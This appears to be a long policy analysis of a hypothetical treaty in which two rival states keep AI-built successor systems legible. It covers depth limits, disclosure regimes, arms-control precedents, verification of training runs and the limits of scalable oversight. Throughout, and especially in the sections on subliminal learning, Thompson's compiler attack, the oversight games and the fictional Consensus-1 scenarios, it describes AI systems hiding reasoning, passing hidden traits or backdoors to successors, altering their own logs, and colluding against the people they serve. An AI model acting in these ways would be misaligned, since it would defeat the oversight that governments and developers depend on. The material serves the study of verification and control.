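Hubinger answers that a design is easier to get pulled from the next training run once there is clear evidence that it has made monitoring worse. This is his main argument against focusing on architecture now. It has some force between companies, because their staff can look at the same results and change their minds.

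The contributor agrees that evidence would help, but doubts that it will arrive in time. A new architecture might be no worse at first and only make unwritten reasoning improve faster from one generation to the next. Suppose that the length of task a model can do without writing anything doubles each generation with a standard design and triples with a new one:

| Generation | Standard design | New design | Ratio |
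|---|---|---|---|
| A2 | 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 1 |
| A3 | 20 minutes | 30 minutes | 1.5 |
| A4 | 40 minutes | 90 minutes | 2.3 |
| A5 | 80 minutes | 270 minutes | 3.4 |

The figures are illustrative, but the published estimate for Astra was uncertain by a factor of two to three in either direction. With measurements that rough, inspectors couldn't be confident of a difference until A5. They would also have no standard A5 to compare it with, because State A would have stopped building standard systems. By then its engineers, software and perhaps chips would all suit the new design.

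For rivals, the contributor's argument seems stronger, because evidence that would persuade a company's own staff has less effect on a government that is already running A2 and suspects the other side's motives. The drawback is occasionally losing a readable design, as with DiffusionGemma.

The contributor suggests that States A and B combine a structural limit with the disputed test. Less depends on the test if the limit has already removed the worst designs. Another contributor's distinction shows what each should cover. A treaty can ban architectures whose serial depth can grow without limit, because they have a precise mathematical definition. It has to rely on tests to find reasoning text that drifts away from ordinary language, which has no such definition.

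### What each side would have to report

A duty to report test results gives State A less reason to manipulate them than a pass mark would, because no result counts as a failure. The duty can also cover tests that are too new or too easy to dispute to have a pass mark, such as one in which researchers plant a hidden fault in a model and see whether auditors find it.

Redwood Research's September 2026 proposal is the most detailed plan for such reports. It asks AI companies to do three things:

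- report regularly on how much unwritten reasoning or communication their architectures allow, with an outside body verifying the figures;
- publish their evidence on monitorability, and let outside experts see the unredacted results and run experiments of their own;
- publish a policy on which architectures they consider risky, what evidence would show that such an architecture is safe to use, and how they trade performance against monitorability.

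The reviews would happen about every six months, and perhaps also whenever a new method produced a model with much greater opaque serial depth. Companies would report roughly what share of their research computing and staff they devote to risky architectures. These reports would give State B a warning well before anyone proposed building A2 with such an architecture.

The proposal's scope suits a treaty especially well. It covers every general-purpose model, including internal research prototypes, that is at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier. Redwood Research wants prototypes in the reports partly because a company can abandon a bad design much more easily at that stage. The moving threshold keeps the number of systems manageable, since each drops out of the reports once public models have been better for six months. But State A could leave a very opaque system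 out of its reports by waiting, even if that system was still helping to design new ones.

Outside reviewers might not need to see the architecture. Redwood Research thinks interviews with employees, and a way for employees to report false statements, could be enough. This would work less well between rival states, because an engineer who told State B's inspectors that State A was lying might face prosecution for espionage. And if A1 made the relevant choice while writing code, perhaps no engineer knows about it.

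*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes a shorter list, which asks developers to let third parties read the chain of thought and to disclose four indicators. These are whether the reasoning is written in natural language, whether it faithfully reflects how the model reached its answer, how much misbehaviour a monitor detects, and how much reading the reasoning helps the monitor (the uplift). In an audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, no company disclosed all four indicators, but each had been reported by at least one frontier developer, so State A would struggle to argue that they are impossible to measure.

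Europe already has a version of this duty. Constantin reports that the EU's code of practice turns the request that developers evaluate and report monitorability into a filing to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose models. The code is voluntary, and companies that sign it send the office a safety report on each of their most advanced models before putting it on the European market. They set their own thresholds for acceptable risk, so a company could report a steep fall in monitorability without breaking any rule. State A could also avoid filing by never selling A2. And the EU's AI Act, the law behind the code, exempts AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, the systems that would concern State B most.

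### From company promises to a commitment between states

How binding the obligation needs to be depends on how much developers lose by keeping their systems monitorable, compared with what society gains. *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Delaney, Guest and Araujo, Institute for AI Policy and Strategy) considers voluntary agreements between companies, domestic policy and international agreements. It describes a coordination problem in which everyone might be better off if developers kept monitorable architectures, but each developer fears that others will overtake it. A promise between companies may hold if developers lose almost nothing by keeping it, but if they lose a lot, companies will need a law and rival states will need a treaty.

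The legibility tax can rise from one generation of AI-designed successors to the next. Keeping communication between agents readable may already sacrifice speed and accuracy. Scribner cites a July 2026 study in which experimental agents that exchanged numbers instead of words finished tasks four times as fast as agents that used text, and were up to 14.6 per cent more accurate. If states matched the strength of their agreement to the legibility tax for A2, the agreement could be too weak one generation later.

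Delaney and colleagues recommend steps that make sense whatever the cost turns out to be. Governments should build the means to verify compliance before any policy requires them, and outside researchers should look for ways to monitor the next architectures in case efforts to preserve the present ones fail. Early preparation is especially important for A and B because AI systems may produce a new generation faster than the two governments can set up an inspectorate.

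Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) calls for "graduated boundaries" that leave research directed by people largely free but impose stronger limits and safeguards, including monitoring, as AI systems gain autonomy and capability. Every agent would have an accountable owner and permissions only for its own task. Controls outside the model would monitor important actions and keep records that others can verify. In high-risk cases, an external brake could shut the system down.

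States A and B could require more inspectability as A1 takes on more of A2's design. A1 might write code to a person's specification under ordinary rules, but if it chose A2's architecture or training signals, inspectors would have to be able to read its reasoning throughout. If they no longer could, A1 would lose permission to make those choices but could still write code. This would give State A a continuing reason to keep A1 legible, because letting A1 make those choices would speed up its research. These rules would also reduce the harm from a system that slipped past the depth limit.

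Microsoft's proposal, however, is mainly about domestic law. *Microsoft warns AI companies can't be trusted to police themselves* (Giella, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, wants the US government to define the "safe frontier". The section on international cooperation covers compatible testing, checks on customers and responses to serious incidents, but the summary of Microsoft's proposals contains no shared limit on how opaque a system may be. Two governments could easily define the safe frontier differently.

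*Today's AI safety posts* (Reece, 2026) quotes a November pledge by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it in research to make future models more capable. Amodei concedes that this is much shorter than the 60 days or more he discusses elsewhere in the post, but he expects it to stop a new model from immediately improving the next one. Two weeks is very little time for State B's inspectors to learn to read A2. But the pledge puts the pause in the right place, between the end of A2's training and the start of its work on A3.

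No two governments had publicly made a commitment of this kind by early December 2026. The nearest precedent between rivals is probably the November 2024 statement by Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that people should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement covers only that decision. It doesn't limit how either side designs its systems or give either side a right to inspect anything.

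### Who has to obey the clause

A treaty binds states, but companies build most frontier AI systems, and AI systems do a growing share of that work. Each member state therefore has to impose the obligation on its companies through its own law. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly requires its members to make it a crime for anyone on their territory to do what the treaty forbids states to do.

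A law against building opaque successors works only if somebody knows a successor is opaque, and A1 might make the change that causes the opacity without any person noticing. Binding A1 itself would help address this problem.

*Treaty-Following AI* proposes agents that generally follow instructions loyally but refuse any action that would violate a designated treaty. The concern is that an AI agent that cares only about its government's interests might break a treaty on its own initiative. Outsiders couldn't tell whether anyone had ordered it to, and might assume the worst. Such an agent is also less restrained than a human official, because it need not fear prison, sanctions or a ruined career, and it is less likely to leak what it has done. The paper's list of possible treaty subjects includes limits on hidden, uninterpretable reasoning and on uncontrollably rapid automated AI research.

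The proposal doesn't treat the AI as a legal person. State A would remain responsible for what A1 did, and the paper supports attributing an agent's actions to the state that deploys it. The refusal would be an engineering safeguard that makes breaches less likely. According to the paper, it should also reduce the need for intrusive inspections, which have undermined arms control agreements before because they risk exposing secrets.

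Applied to succession, this would give State B the commitment it wants most, an A1 that won't build an opaque A2 even if State A orders it to. But the paper deals only with agents that states deploy, and a company would probably be running A1. A developer could also divide the work so that no single agent saw enough of A2's design to recognise a breach. And State B could confirm that A1 was built to refuse only by inspecting A1, so the commitment can add to A1's legibility but can't replace it. The commitment will also keep A3 legible only if A1 builds A2 to refuse as well.

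### Treaties that covered weapons nobody had designed yet

Arms control negotiators have faced a milder version of this problem, because treaties often outlast the weapons they were written for. Some of their solutions have lasted better than others.

The United States and the Soviet Union learned about each other's missiles partly by intercepting telemetry, the signals that missiles send back during flight tests. SALT II, which the two countries signed in 1979 but never brought into force, allowed them to encrypt telemetry except when encryption would impede verification. They argued about that exception for years. The United States accused the Soviet Union of encrypting information needed for verification, and the Soviet Union asked which information that was. Answering would have shown how much American intelligence could intercept.

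START, signed in 1991, was stricter. Each side had to take measurements on board during every test flight of the missiles the treaty covered, broadcast all of them, and give the other side recordings and the information needed to interpret them. The treaty also banned encryption, with limited exceptions, and neither side had to prove that hiding particular data impeded verification.

For AI, a rule like SALT II's would forbid State A from making A2's reasoning unreadable where that impeded inspection. To invoke the rule, State B would have to explain what it had failed to understand, which would show State A's engineers what State B's inspectors could see. A rule like START's would require A2 to write out its reasoning and State A to hand over complete records. The analogy is limited because a sentence in A2's reasoning can gradually change meaning, unlike a reading from a missile's accelerometer.

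SALT II also allowed each side one new type of light intercontinental missile, and counted a missile as new if certain measurements, such as its length or launch weight, differed by more than 5 per cent from an existing type's. The Soviet Union used its allowance on one missile and presented another, the SS-25, as a modernised version of an old one. The United States said the SS-25 was a second new type, and encrypted telemetry made the dispute harder to resolve. State A would find it even easier to present A2 as an update of A1, since developers revise their systems continually and two systems with identical architectures can differ greatly in legibility. An inheritance clause should therefore apply to every system above a certain capability, whether or not anyone calls it new.

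Under New START, which expired in February 2026, a side that believed a new kind of strategic weapon was emerging could raise the matter in a joint commission. It had a right to discuss the weapon but no power to delay it. That may be tolerable for a missile that takes a decade to develop and deploy. But A2 could be designing A3 within weeks, so the default has to be that State A waits until both sides have agreed how to treat the design.

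The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 handled future inventions best because it defines a chemical weapon by purpose. Any toxic chemical counts unless its holder intends it for a permitted use, such as medicine or industry, and keeps it in types and quantities that fit that use. This rule, known as the general purpose criterion, covers a new poison from the day somebody makes it. The Novichok nerve agent used in the 2018 attack in Salisbury, England, was not on any of the convention's lists, but the convention already prohibited it. Members added Novichok agents to the lists the following year.

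A and B could adopt the same structure. They could prohibit all unreadable reasoning, memory and communication, by whatever technique, beyond the amount an ordinary model needs to produce its next piece of text. They would measure the amount by opaque serial depth. They can't ban unreadable computation outright, because every neural network does some between one word and the next. A general rule also needs detailed annexes, like the convention's lists, because purpose is hard to prove and inspectors work faster when they have something definite to look for.

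### A sample clause for States A and B

An inheritance clause that used these lessons might read as follows.

1. This article covers every general-purpose AI system that a Party, or anyone under its jurisdiction, trains or runs, if it is at least as capable as the best public system of six months earlier. It also covers research prototypes of that capability, and any AI system, however old, that helps to design, train or write code for a covered system.
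2. No covered system may reason, store memories or communicate in unreadable form beyond the limits in Annex A. Its opaque serial depth may not exceed twice that of the reference model, measured at the highest setting that its code allows.
3. A covered system may not work on a successor until 60 days after its own training ends, and until a monitor run by the joint inspectorate has reliably caught it in the concealment tests in Annex B.
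4. A Party shall give 60 days' notice before training a covered system. The notice shall describe the architecture and training recipe, and name every AI system that contributed to either or to the training data.
5. If the methods in Annex A can't measure a design, no Party may train it until both Parties agree how to do so.
6. Each Party shall build its covered systems to refuse work on any successor that would breach this article, and to build the same refusal into the successors they design.
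7. Only people whom both Parties appoint may change the annexes.

Suppose the reference model is A1, which has a depth of about 8,500, so the limit is 17,000. State A could try to make A2 less legible in several ways.

| What State A does | What happens under the clause |
|---|---|
| Designs A2 to run its layers eight times per token, for a depth of 68,000 | Breaches paragraph 2, and State B learns of it before training |
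| Declares two loops but leaves a setting that allows sixteen | Breaches paragraph 2, which counts the highest setting |
| Keeps a very deep A2 in the laboratory to teach a shallow A3 | Breaches paragraph 2, because prototypes count |
| Lets A1 invent an architecture that nobody can measure | Has to wait under paragraph 5 |
| Trains A2 on outcomes until its words carry hidden meanings | Meets the depth limit; the tests in paragraph 3 may catch it |
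| Improves pretraining so that A2 needs to write much less | Meets the depth limit; the tests in paragraph 3 decide |

The clause works best against changes of architecture, because State B can object to them before State A has spent anything on training. It is weaker against changes that come from training, which only the concealment tests can detect, and the two states will argue over the result when a finished model fails. The clause improves State B's position in these arguments by barring A2 from work on A3 until the joint inspectorate passes A2, though State A could still use A2 for everything else.

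Paragraph 3 would be hard to apply to continual training. If State A updates A2 every week, its training never ends, and a strict reading would keep A2 out of research permanently. State A would ask for an exemption for small updates, and the parties would again argue about what counts as new. A workable compromise might exempt updates up to a fixed amount of computing, counted in total since the last full inspection so that State A couldn't split a large change into many small ones.

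The depth limit would also need revision. Ordinary growth in model size would use up the allowance in three to four years, and the Astra case suggests that a limit this loose guarantees little in the meantime. A tighter limit would protect State B better but would need renegotiating sooner, perhaps when one side was ahead and no longer wanted a limit.

Paragraph 6 would have the most effect if it worked, because it would affect every design decision and not only what happens at inspections. It is also the hardest to verify, so State B should treat it as a bonus and concede nothing for it. The rest of the clause depends on the notice in paragraph 4. If State A trained A2 in secret, it would breach almost every paragraph, but the clause would give State B no way to find out that A2 existed.

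## How could rivals check a successor that an AI built?

The notice in the sample clause would give State B a description of A2's architecture and training recipe before training starts. But A1 may have written much of that recipe. Even if State A's engineers hand it over in good faith and B's inspectors read all of it and find nothing wrong, A2 could still contain something that A1 hid. Inspectors therefore have to check the process that produced A2 as well as its design. They also have to look for systems that State A never declared.

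### A compiler that passes on a hidden change

Programmers have known a simpler version of this problem for decades. It concerns compilers, which translate human-readable source code into instructions that a machine can run. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained how to hide a change in a compiler so that nobody could find it by reading source code.

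Programmers often write a compiler in the language it compiles, so each version translates the source code of the next. Thompson began with a harmless example. Suppose a compiler doesn't recognise "\v", the code for a vertical tab. A programmer adds a line to the compiler's source code defining "\v" as character 11, then recompiles it. The programmer can then replace that line with one that amounts to "\v means \v", because the working compiler already contains the number. The source code no longer contains 11, but every later version still handles "\v" correctly.

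Ken Thompson changed a Unix compiler in two ways. The first change made it add a secret password whenever it compiled the login program. The second made it insert both changes whenever it compiled a new version of itself. He could then delete the changes from the compiler's source code. Anyone who read the source of the compiler and the login program would find nothing wrong, but recompiling both with the altered compiler would put the secret password back.

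A1 is in a similar position to the compiler. If A1 writes A2's training code and data, and A2 does the same for A3, a hidden flaw could pass from each model to the next without appearing in any recipe that inspectors read.

Many people thought Thompson's attack had no effective defence until David A. Wheeler published one, which he set out most fully in his dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009). The method needs a second, independent compiler. In the simplest case, the suspect compiler's supplier says it was built by compiling its own source code with an earlier copy of itself. The check then has three steps:

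1. Compile that source code with the independent compiler.
2. Use the resulting program to compile the same source code again.
3. Compare the second result with the suspect compiler, bit for bit.

The program from step 1 will look different from the suspect compiler because a different compiler made it. But both should do what the source code specifies, so they should translate the same text into the same output. If the suspect compiler contains a hidden change, the program from step 1 won't have it, and the comparison in step 3 will fail.

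The independent compiler can be slow or even malicious, as long as nothing hidden in it affects this test. An attacker would have to corrupt both compilers, and the defender can choose or write the second one after the attack. Wheeler proved that the method works under stated assumptions and tried it on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and one that was deliberately corrupted.

Passing the test shows only that a compiler matches its source code, so somebody still has to read that code. In 2016, programmers found that a Microsoft compiler was quietly adding code that reported on how programs ran. Wheeler notes that his method wouldn't typically detect such additions.

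### What carries over to AI training

An AI system's training code, data and settings are the closest thing it has to source code, and its weights are the closest thing to the finished program. State B could train A2 again on its own machines, using the code, data and settings that State A declared, and compare the weights. A mismatch would suggest that State A had added training it didn't declare.

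Wheeler's method requires the suspect compiler to give the same output every time. Large training runs usually don't, because thousands of chips add numbers in varying orders and the rounding differs slightly. Engineers can make a run repeatable, though slower, and a treaty could require them to. Repeating a whole frontier run would also cost about as much as the original.

A match would prove much less for A2 than it does for a compiler. Once programmers know that a compiler's source code is accurate, they can review it as they would any other code. A2's recipe includes a vast amount of training data, much of it produced by A1, and nobody can read that data and tell what a model will learn from it.

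State B also can't bring in an independent builder as easily as it could to check a compiled program. Two correct compilers turn the same source code into programs that behave alike. But if A1 and B1 each wrote training data for the same model, the data and the resulting models would differ even if no one had tampered with them.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Experiments on subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues first reported in 2025, show how little an inspector might learn from reading the training data. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it loves cats, and ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything but numbers, then train a second model, the student, on the remaining answers. The student sometimes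 answers "cat" when asked for its favourite animal.

*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that the original experiments found this only when teacher and student started from the same base model. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, summarise the explanation that if two models start from the same weights, training one to imitate the other's outputs, on any subject, tends to move its weights in the direction the other's have already moved. State A would create these conditions whenever it updated A1 with data from A1 instead of starting again from new weights.

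Later studies disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they trained all of a student's weights instead of a small set of added ones. It also depended on context. In one test, a student's rate of naming wolves rose from 8.9 to 50.4 per cent when its instructions matched those used in training, but only to 12.9 per cent when the researchers removed the instructions. They call the effect an unstable way to transmit behaviour. Inspectors could easily miss a trait that appears only in certain contexts.

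Tang and colleagues did find the effect when they trained all the weights of a small model. They also found it between models with different starting weights, training data, sizes and architectures, though it was usually much weaker. For each pairing, they counted the students that preferred the animal more strongly than every comparison student did.

| Teacher and student | Students above every comparison | Median rise among those students |
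|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

These models had between 160 million and about a billion parameters. The strongest transfer between different models often came after the student had trained long enough to damage its language ability. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer in either direction between an OLMo model and a Qwen model. Using a different base model therefore makes this kind of transfer much less reliable but doesn't rule it out.

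A1 might not have to write any data to have such an influence. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) tests a method that only selects from existing data, in this case pairs of answers with one marked as better. A teacher model scores each pair by how much more it favours the marked answer when told to be, for example, extremely sycophantic. Training a student model on the highest-scoring pairs passes on the trait, even when the student is unrelated to the teacher. A1 could pass on a trait in the same way by filtering A2's training data, even if people wrote every item in it.

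Inspectors have some ways to look for hidden traits. The same paper presents a tool that recovers a description of the trait from the data, and *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* identifies traits from changes in a student's weights. Inspectors could also take a small model with the same base as A1, train it on a sample of A2's data, and watch for changes, since sharing that base should make it the most sensitive. But Tang and colleagues warn that weak transfer to one student doesn't rule out strong transfer to another.

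Most of this research concerns the transmission of preferences for particular animals. Researchers have also transmitted backdoors, which are hidden behaviours triggered by a particular input. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) leaves closed frontier models to future work. None of these experiments tested whether a habit of concealing reasoning can be transmitted this way.

### Checking the training run

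Inspectors can at least establish whether State A trained A2 as it said. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes a test that takes less computation than repeating the whole run. State A saves snapshots of A2's weights throughout training. Inspectors choose pairs of neighbouring snapshots at random, repeat the training between them, and check whether they get the second snapshot.

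Suppose the run has 1,000 such segments and State A has falsified ten. Repeating 50 segments would give inspectors about a 40 per cent chance of choosing at least one falsified segment. Repeating 300 would raise that to 97 per cent, but would take nearly a third as much computing as the original run. If State A had falsified only one segment, the chances would be 5 and 30 per cent.

Inspectors have to read the training code as well as rerun it. State A could submit "training" code that overwrites the weights with numbers it had computed earlier and hidden in the data. The inspectors would then reproduce the second snapshot perfectly, even though the declared training had never happened.

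State A won't want State B's engineers to see its full training record. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests sending the record to a data centre that both sides trust, which would repeat parts of the training run and could check almost any property of it. Individual chips could also save signed snapshots of their memory during training, making the record harder to fake afterwards. Inspectors would then try to show that only the declared record could have produced those snapshots, for example by testing whether the model had memorised the data it had supposedly just seen. The paper estimated that this kind of logging was one to five years away.

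Such records could also reveal which techniques State A used. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) gives the example of checking whether a model underwent reinforcement learning. According to the paper, this check would probably not be very useful by itself, but State B would still want the result, because training on outcomes can make a model's written reasoning lose its ordinary meaning. The paper describes verifying what goals a model was trained to follow as an open problem, especially without exposing secrets.

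Signed training records already work on a small scale. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a system that trains a model for an engineer and then issues a signed list of the data, settings and results, which anyone can compare with the actual files. So far it handles only classification and regression models that work on tables or images.

If A1 had planted something in A2's training data, all these checks could still pass. The record would be accurate, and repeating the training would reproduce the planted trait.

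### Inspecting the research

Inspectors might learn more from watching how State A developed the recipe. The most detailed treaty text on this is MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a proposed agreement between the United States, China and other states. Its purpose is to stop progress towards superintelligence, whereas A and B want to keep building systems they can inspect, but checking research inside a rival's laboratories is difficult in both cases.

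The draft would ban some research on AI algorithms. Each country would have an agency that keeps in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and penalises violations. International inspectors could interview people who used to work on the banned topics, keep track of where they live and work, and place auditors inside organisations whose work is hard to distinguish from banned research. Researchers who accidentally discovered something banned could report it through a secure channel.

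These methods rely on there being few people who can do the work. In 2025 David Luan, then head of an AI research laboratory at Amazon, said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a very large computing budget to develop a frontier model. Inspectors could plausibly keep track of that many people. But if A1 can do the same research, State A can run thousands of copies of it, and the copies will not give inspectors the clues that people do when they change jobs or confide in a colleague.

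Research by an AI leaves a fuller record than research by people. State A could log every experiment A1 ran, every file it changed and every message it sent. State B's inspectors could ask for the logs behind a particular choice, such as keeping one set of training data and rejecting another. State A might redact much of this material, as Anthropic did with METR's evidence. The logs would help only if A1's reasoning stayed readable and A1 couldn't edit them.

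| Check | What it could establish | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| Signed training records | That the files match the declared run | Works for small, simple models |
| Repeating sampled segments | That the declared training produced the weights | Proposed for treaties |
| Memory snapshots from chips | That State A didn't invent the record later | Rated one to five years away in 2025 |
| Tracking chips and their use | That no large run went undeclared | Proposed |
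| Interviews, auditors and research logs | How State A and A1 arrived at the recipe | Proposed between states; companies host some outside evaluators |

### A second line of systems

State A could pass every check on A2 while running an opaque system elsewhere. The hidden system could do the most important research while inspectors saw only A2. It could also supply ideas or training data for the declared line, which would then improve faster than inspectors could explain from its records.

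Scher and colleagues would look for hidden projects mainly by finding the chips. Their draft bans training runs above 10^24 operations and requires approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. It also bans keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a common type of AI chip, outside monitored buildings. At a realistic speed of 4 × 10^14 operations per second each, 16 H100s would take about 18 days to perform 10^22 operations and about five years to perform 10^24. Countries would look for existing chips using sales records, mandatory reports, electricity use, intelligence work, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections.

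This would be harder under a legibility agreement, because large training runs would remain legal. Inspectors would need to account for how State A used its chips, much as nuclear inspectors account for uranium. Suppose State A runs 100,000 chips at the same speed all year, and inspectors can explain 97 per cent of the use. The other 3 per cent could hide a training run of nearly 4 × 10^25 operations, almost 40 times the draft's upper threshold.

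A hidden line might also need much less than that, because State A could copy the weights of A1, which had passed inspection, and secretly train the copy further. Scher and colleagues point out that better algorithms and data keep raising what a given amount of computing can achieve, so any fixed threshold allows more capable systems over time. Whistleblowers may become rarer too, because a secret project run largely by AI needs fewer people.

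### When the inspector is weaker than the system

A1 can produce more code, data and logs than State B's people can read, so B will have to use AI to inspect them. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight a research process needs and the oversight it gets. Automation could widen this gap, or narrow it by helping with oversight. The paper also points out that an organisation may have the capacity to oversee its research but decide not to pay for that oversight.

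Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how well weaker models oversee stronger ones. They had language models play four games, each with an overseer and an opponent that tries to defeat it. They rated the players with Elo scores, the system used in chess, in which

chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(gap / 400))

and the gap is the opponent's rating minus the overseer's. With a gap of zero, each wins half the time. With a gap of 400, the overseer wins once in 11 games.

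Each model also has a rating for general ability, and the researchers worked out how a gap in this rating affects each game. They estimated the following success rates when the opponent was rated 400 points higher.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Overseer succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly an enemy | 13.5% |
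| Backdoor Code | Spot a flaw that the opponent hid in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

The figure for Debate is less impressive than it looks, because a judge who guessed would be right half the time.

These estimates allow for nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted checker for the next. Smaller gaps make each step safer, but every step has to succeed. Whether nesting helps depends on whether the game favours the overseer when the players are equally able. Suppose the final opponent is 400 points ahead in general ability, and each point of general ability adds one point to a player's rating in the game.

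| Number of steps | Overseer has a 400-point advantage between equals | Neither side has an advantage between equals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 9% |
| 2 | 58% | 6% |
| 3 | 56% | 3% |

A second step improves the odds a little when the game favours the overseer, but every extra step makes them worse when the game is even. State B therefore can't assume that a chain of inspecting systems, each checking the next, will let it keep up with A2.

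Backdoor Code is the game most like inspecting training code that A1 wrote. Stronger opponents did better mainly because more of their planted flaws worked, rather than because the flaws were harder to find. The 10 per cent figure is extrapolated from fitted trends. In the games actually played, even the strongest opponents won little more than half the time against the weakest overseers. The models dated from early 2025 and their planted flaws were often obvious to people, so both sides would play differently today.

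Knowing what to check may matter more for an AI inspector than general ability. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested nine models as safety monitors and gave them all the information they needed. They fell an average of 39.1 percentage points short of the best possible result. The more capable models were not noticeably better, though a test of only nine models could have detected only a large difference. A 20-line program did the job perfectly, because it only had to check whether a value was of the right kind for the field requested. When the researchers told models what to compare, the models scored 99.7 and 100 per cent.

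This is encouraging for State B when inspectors know what to look for, such as an undeclared memory format or an unexplained change to the training rewards. A simple program could then catch what a powerful model would overlook. Such a program would help much less if A1 devised a new way to conceal something, because nobody would know what to look for.

### Building the successor together

States A and B could avoid some of these problems by building one successor jointly. In *trade or merge?*, a 2008 message to an online mailing list, the computer scientist Wei Dai suggested that two AIs might do this themselves. Two companies that want to cooperate can trade, which requires contracts and enforcement, or merge, which brings the cost of managing a larger organisation. Two AIs could merge by creating a third that pursues a weighted average of their goals and giving it everything they own.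 Each would have to check the new AI only once, while it was being built. Dai thought this would be much easier than verifying what code an existing AI is running.

Joint construction removes several difficulties. Both states would watch the training run, so neither would have to reconstruct it from records. Each could reject data that the other's AI had produced. Leskelä makes a similar argument for a more modest project, a jointly built arbitrator whose only job is to judge whether other systems intend to keep their commitments. If several systems of similar ability build it together, none of them can easily bias it in secret. However, the arbitrator would need far more computing power than any system it judged and would have to grow as those systems grew, so the trust it provided might not justify the resources.

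The weak point of this approach is verification. Dai imagined an AI with an explicit goal that others could read in its design, but A and B would be watching a neural network being trained. They could confirm that the training followed the agreed recipe without knowing what goals resulted. Any hidden influence in the data from A1 or B1 would pass into the joint system as it would into A2. Each state would also gain little by joining if it could keep an undeclared system of its own.

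*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that a group of forecasters published in 2025, describes a worse possibility. In one of its endings, the leading American and Chinese AIs both have goals that their developers never intended, and they secretly agree to support each other against the humans. In 2029 they propose a peace deal in which a single successor, Consensus-1, will replace them both. The two AIs design it together, and the United States replaces its chips under international monitoring. Consensus-1 is built around a compromise between the two AIs that leaves out the people they work for, and it later kills almost everyone.

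A note in the scenario defends the general idea, arguing that two countries could build a system bound to obey a treaty if people had solved the problem of controlling such systems. Once the system ran most of each country's infrastructure, it would help expose any data centres either side had hidden. Cheating would be dangerous even partway through the handover, because the cheater would have to fight the part of its own infrastructure that the system already ran.

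In a later story, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), the US government first orders two rival AIs to test each other. One is dangerous, but it has already altered its own logs, and it casts enough suspicion on the other that human experts find the results ambiguous. Three AIs eventually design Consensus-1 to enforce both an arms control treaty and a private deal to divide outer space among themselves. Only a few senior people in one government know about the private deal. The treaty needs new chips that can run only Consensus-1, and these take most of a year to make.

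These stories identify a gap in the case for joint construction, though they aren't evidence that AIs would collude. A and B would each be guarding against the other state, not against collusion between A1 and B1. If A1 and B1 did most of the design and checking, the two governments could learn little from their agreement. The states could make collusion harder by letting A1 and B1 communicate only in text that people can read, by using older and weaker systems to search for flaws, and by having people from both sides choose the training signals. Each of these steps would slow the project down, and a state that thought it was ahead would be the least willing to accept the delay.

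## When would a party abandon the requirement?

State A has most reason to abandon the requirement if legibility puts it at a disadvantage at every generation, if each generation helps to build the next, and if it expects the next generation or two to settle the rivalry. A disadvantage that is at first too small to justify breaking a treaty can then grow until it is large enough. A also has reasons to stay, chiefly its fear of a system it can't inspect and the value of having others believe it, but some of these reasons weaken as the systems improve.

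### How a small advantage grows

Suppose opaque designs improve by 50 per cent per generation and legible ones by 40 per cent, and A and B start level. If A secretly switches to opaque designs, its lead after n generations is

(1.5 / 1.4)^n

or about 1.07 after one generation, 1.3 after four and 2 after ten.

These rates are illustrative, since measurements of the legibility tax range from almost nothing to a thousandfold increase in computing. Whether the tax applies once or in every generation matters as much as its size. If a 7 per cent tax applies only once, and legible designs then improve as fast as opaque ones, the defector's lead stays at 1.07. Guide Labs' concept module would be a one-off tax of this kind, since it lowered performance by a small, fixed amount at every scale tested. After four generations, a one-off tax that gave the defector a lead of 1.25 would matter less than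 a 7 per cent tax in each generation.

Opaque systems may also make more serious errors, because engineers can't find faults by reading the systems' reasoning. Suppose A has to scrap every fifth opaque system and gains nothing from that generation.

| Assumption | Defector's lead after 4 generations | After 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Legibility costs 7% every generation | 1.32 | 1.99 |
| Legibility costs 7% once | 1.07 | 1.07 |
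| Legibility costs 7% every generation, but every fifth opaque system fails | 1.32 | 0.89 |

In the last case, the party that abandons the requirement appears to be winning for four generations but ends up behind. At these growth rates, opacity gives no advantage in the long run if more than about one in six opaque systems fails.

All three cases assume that a state with better AI improves at the same percentage rate as a state with worse AI. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, drops that assumption. His model compares how much a gain in research ability speeds up later research with how much harder research becomes as it advances. A small gain grows from one development cycle to the next if the ratio of the two is above 1, and fades if it is below 1. To apply this to A's lead, suppose that any gap, measured on a logarithmic scale, shrinks or grows by a fifth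 with each generation.

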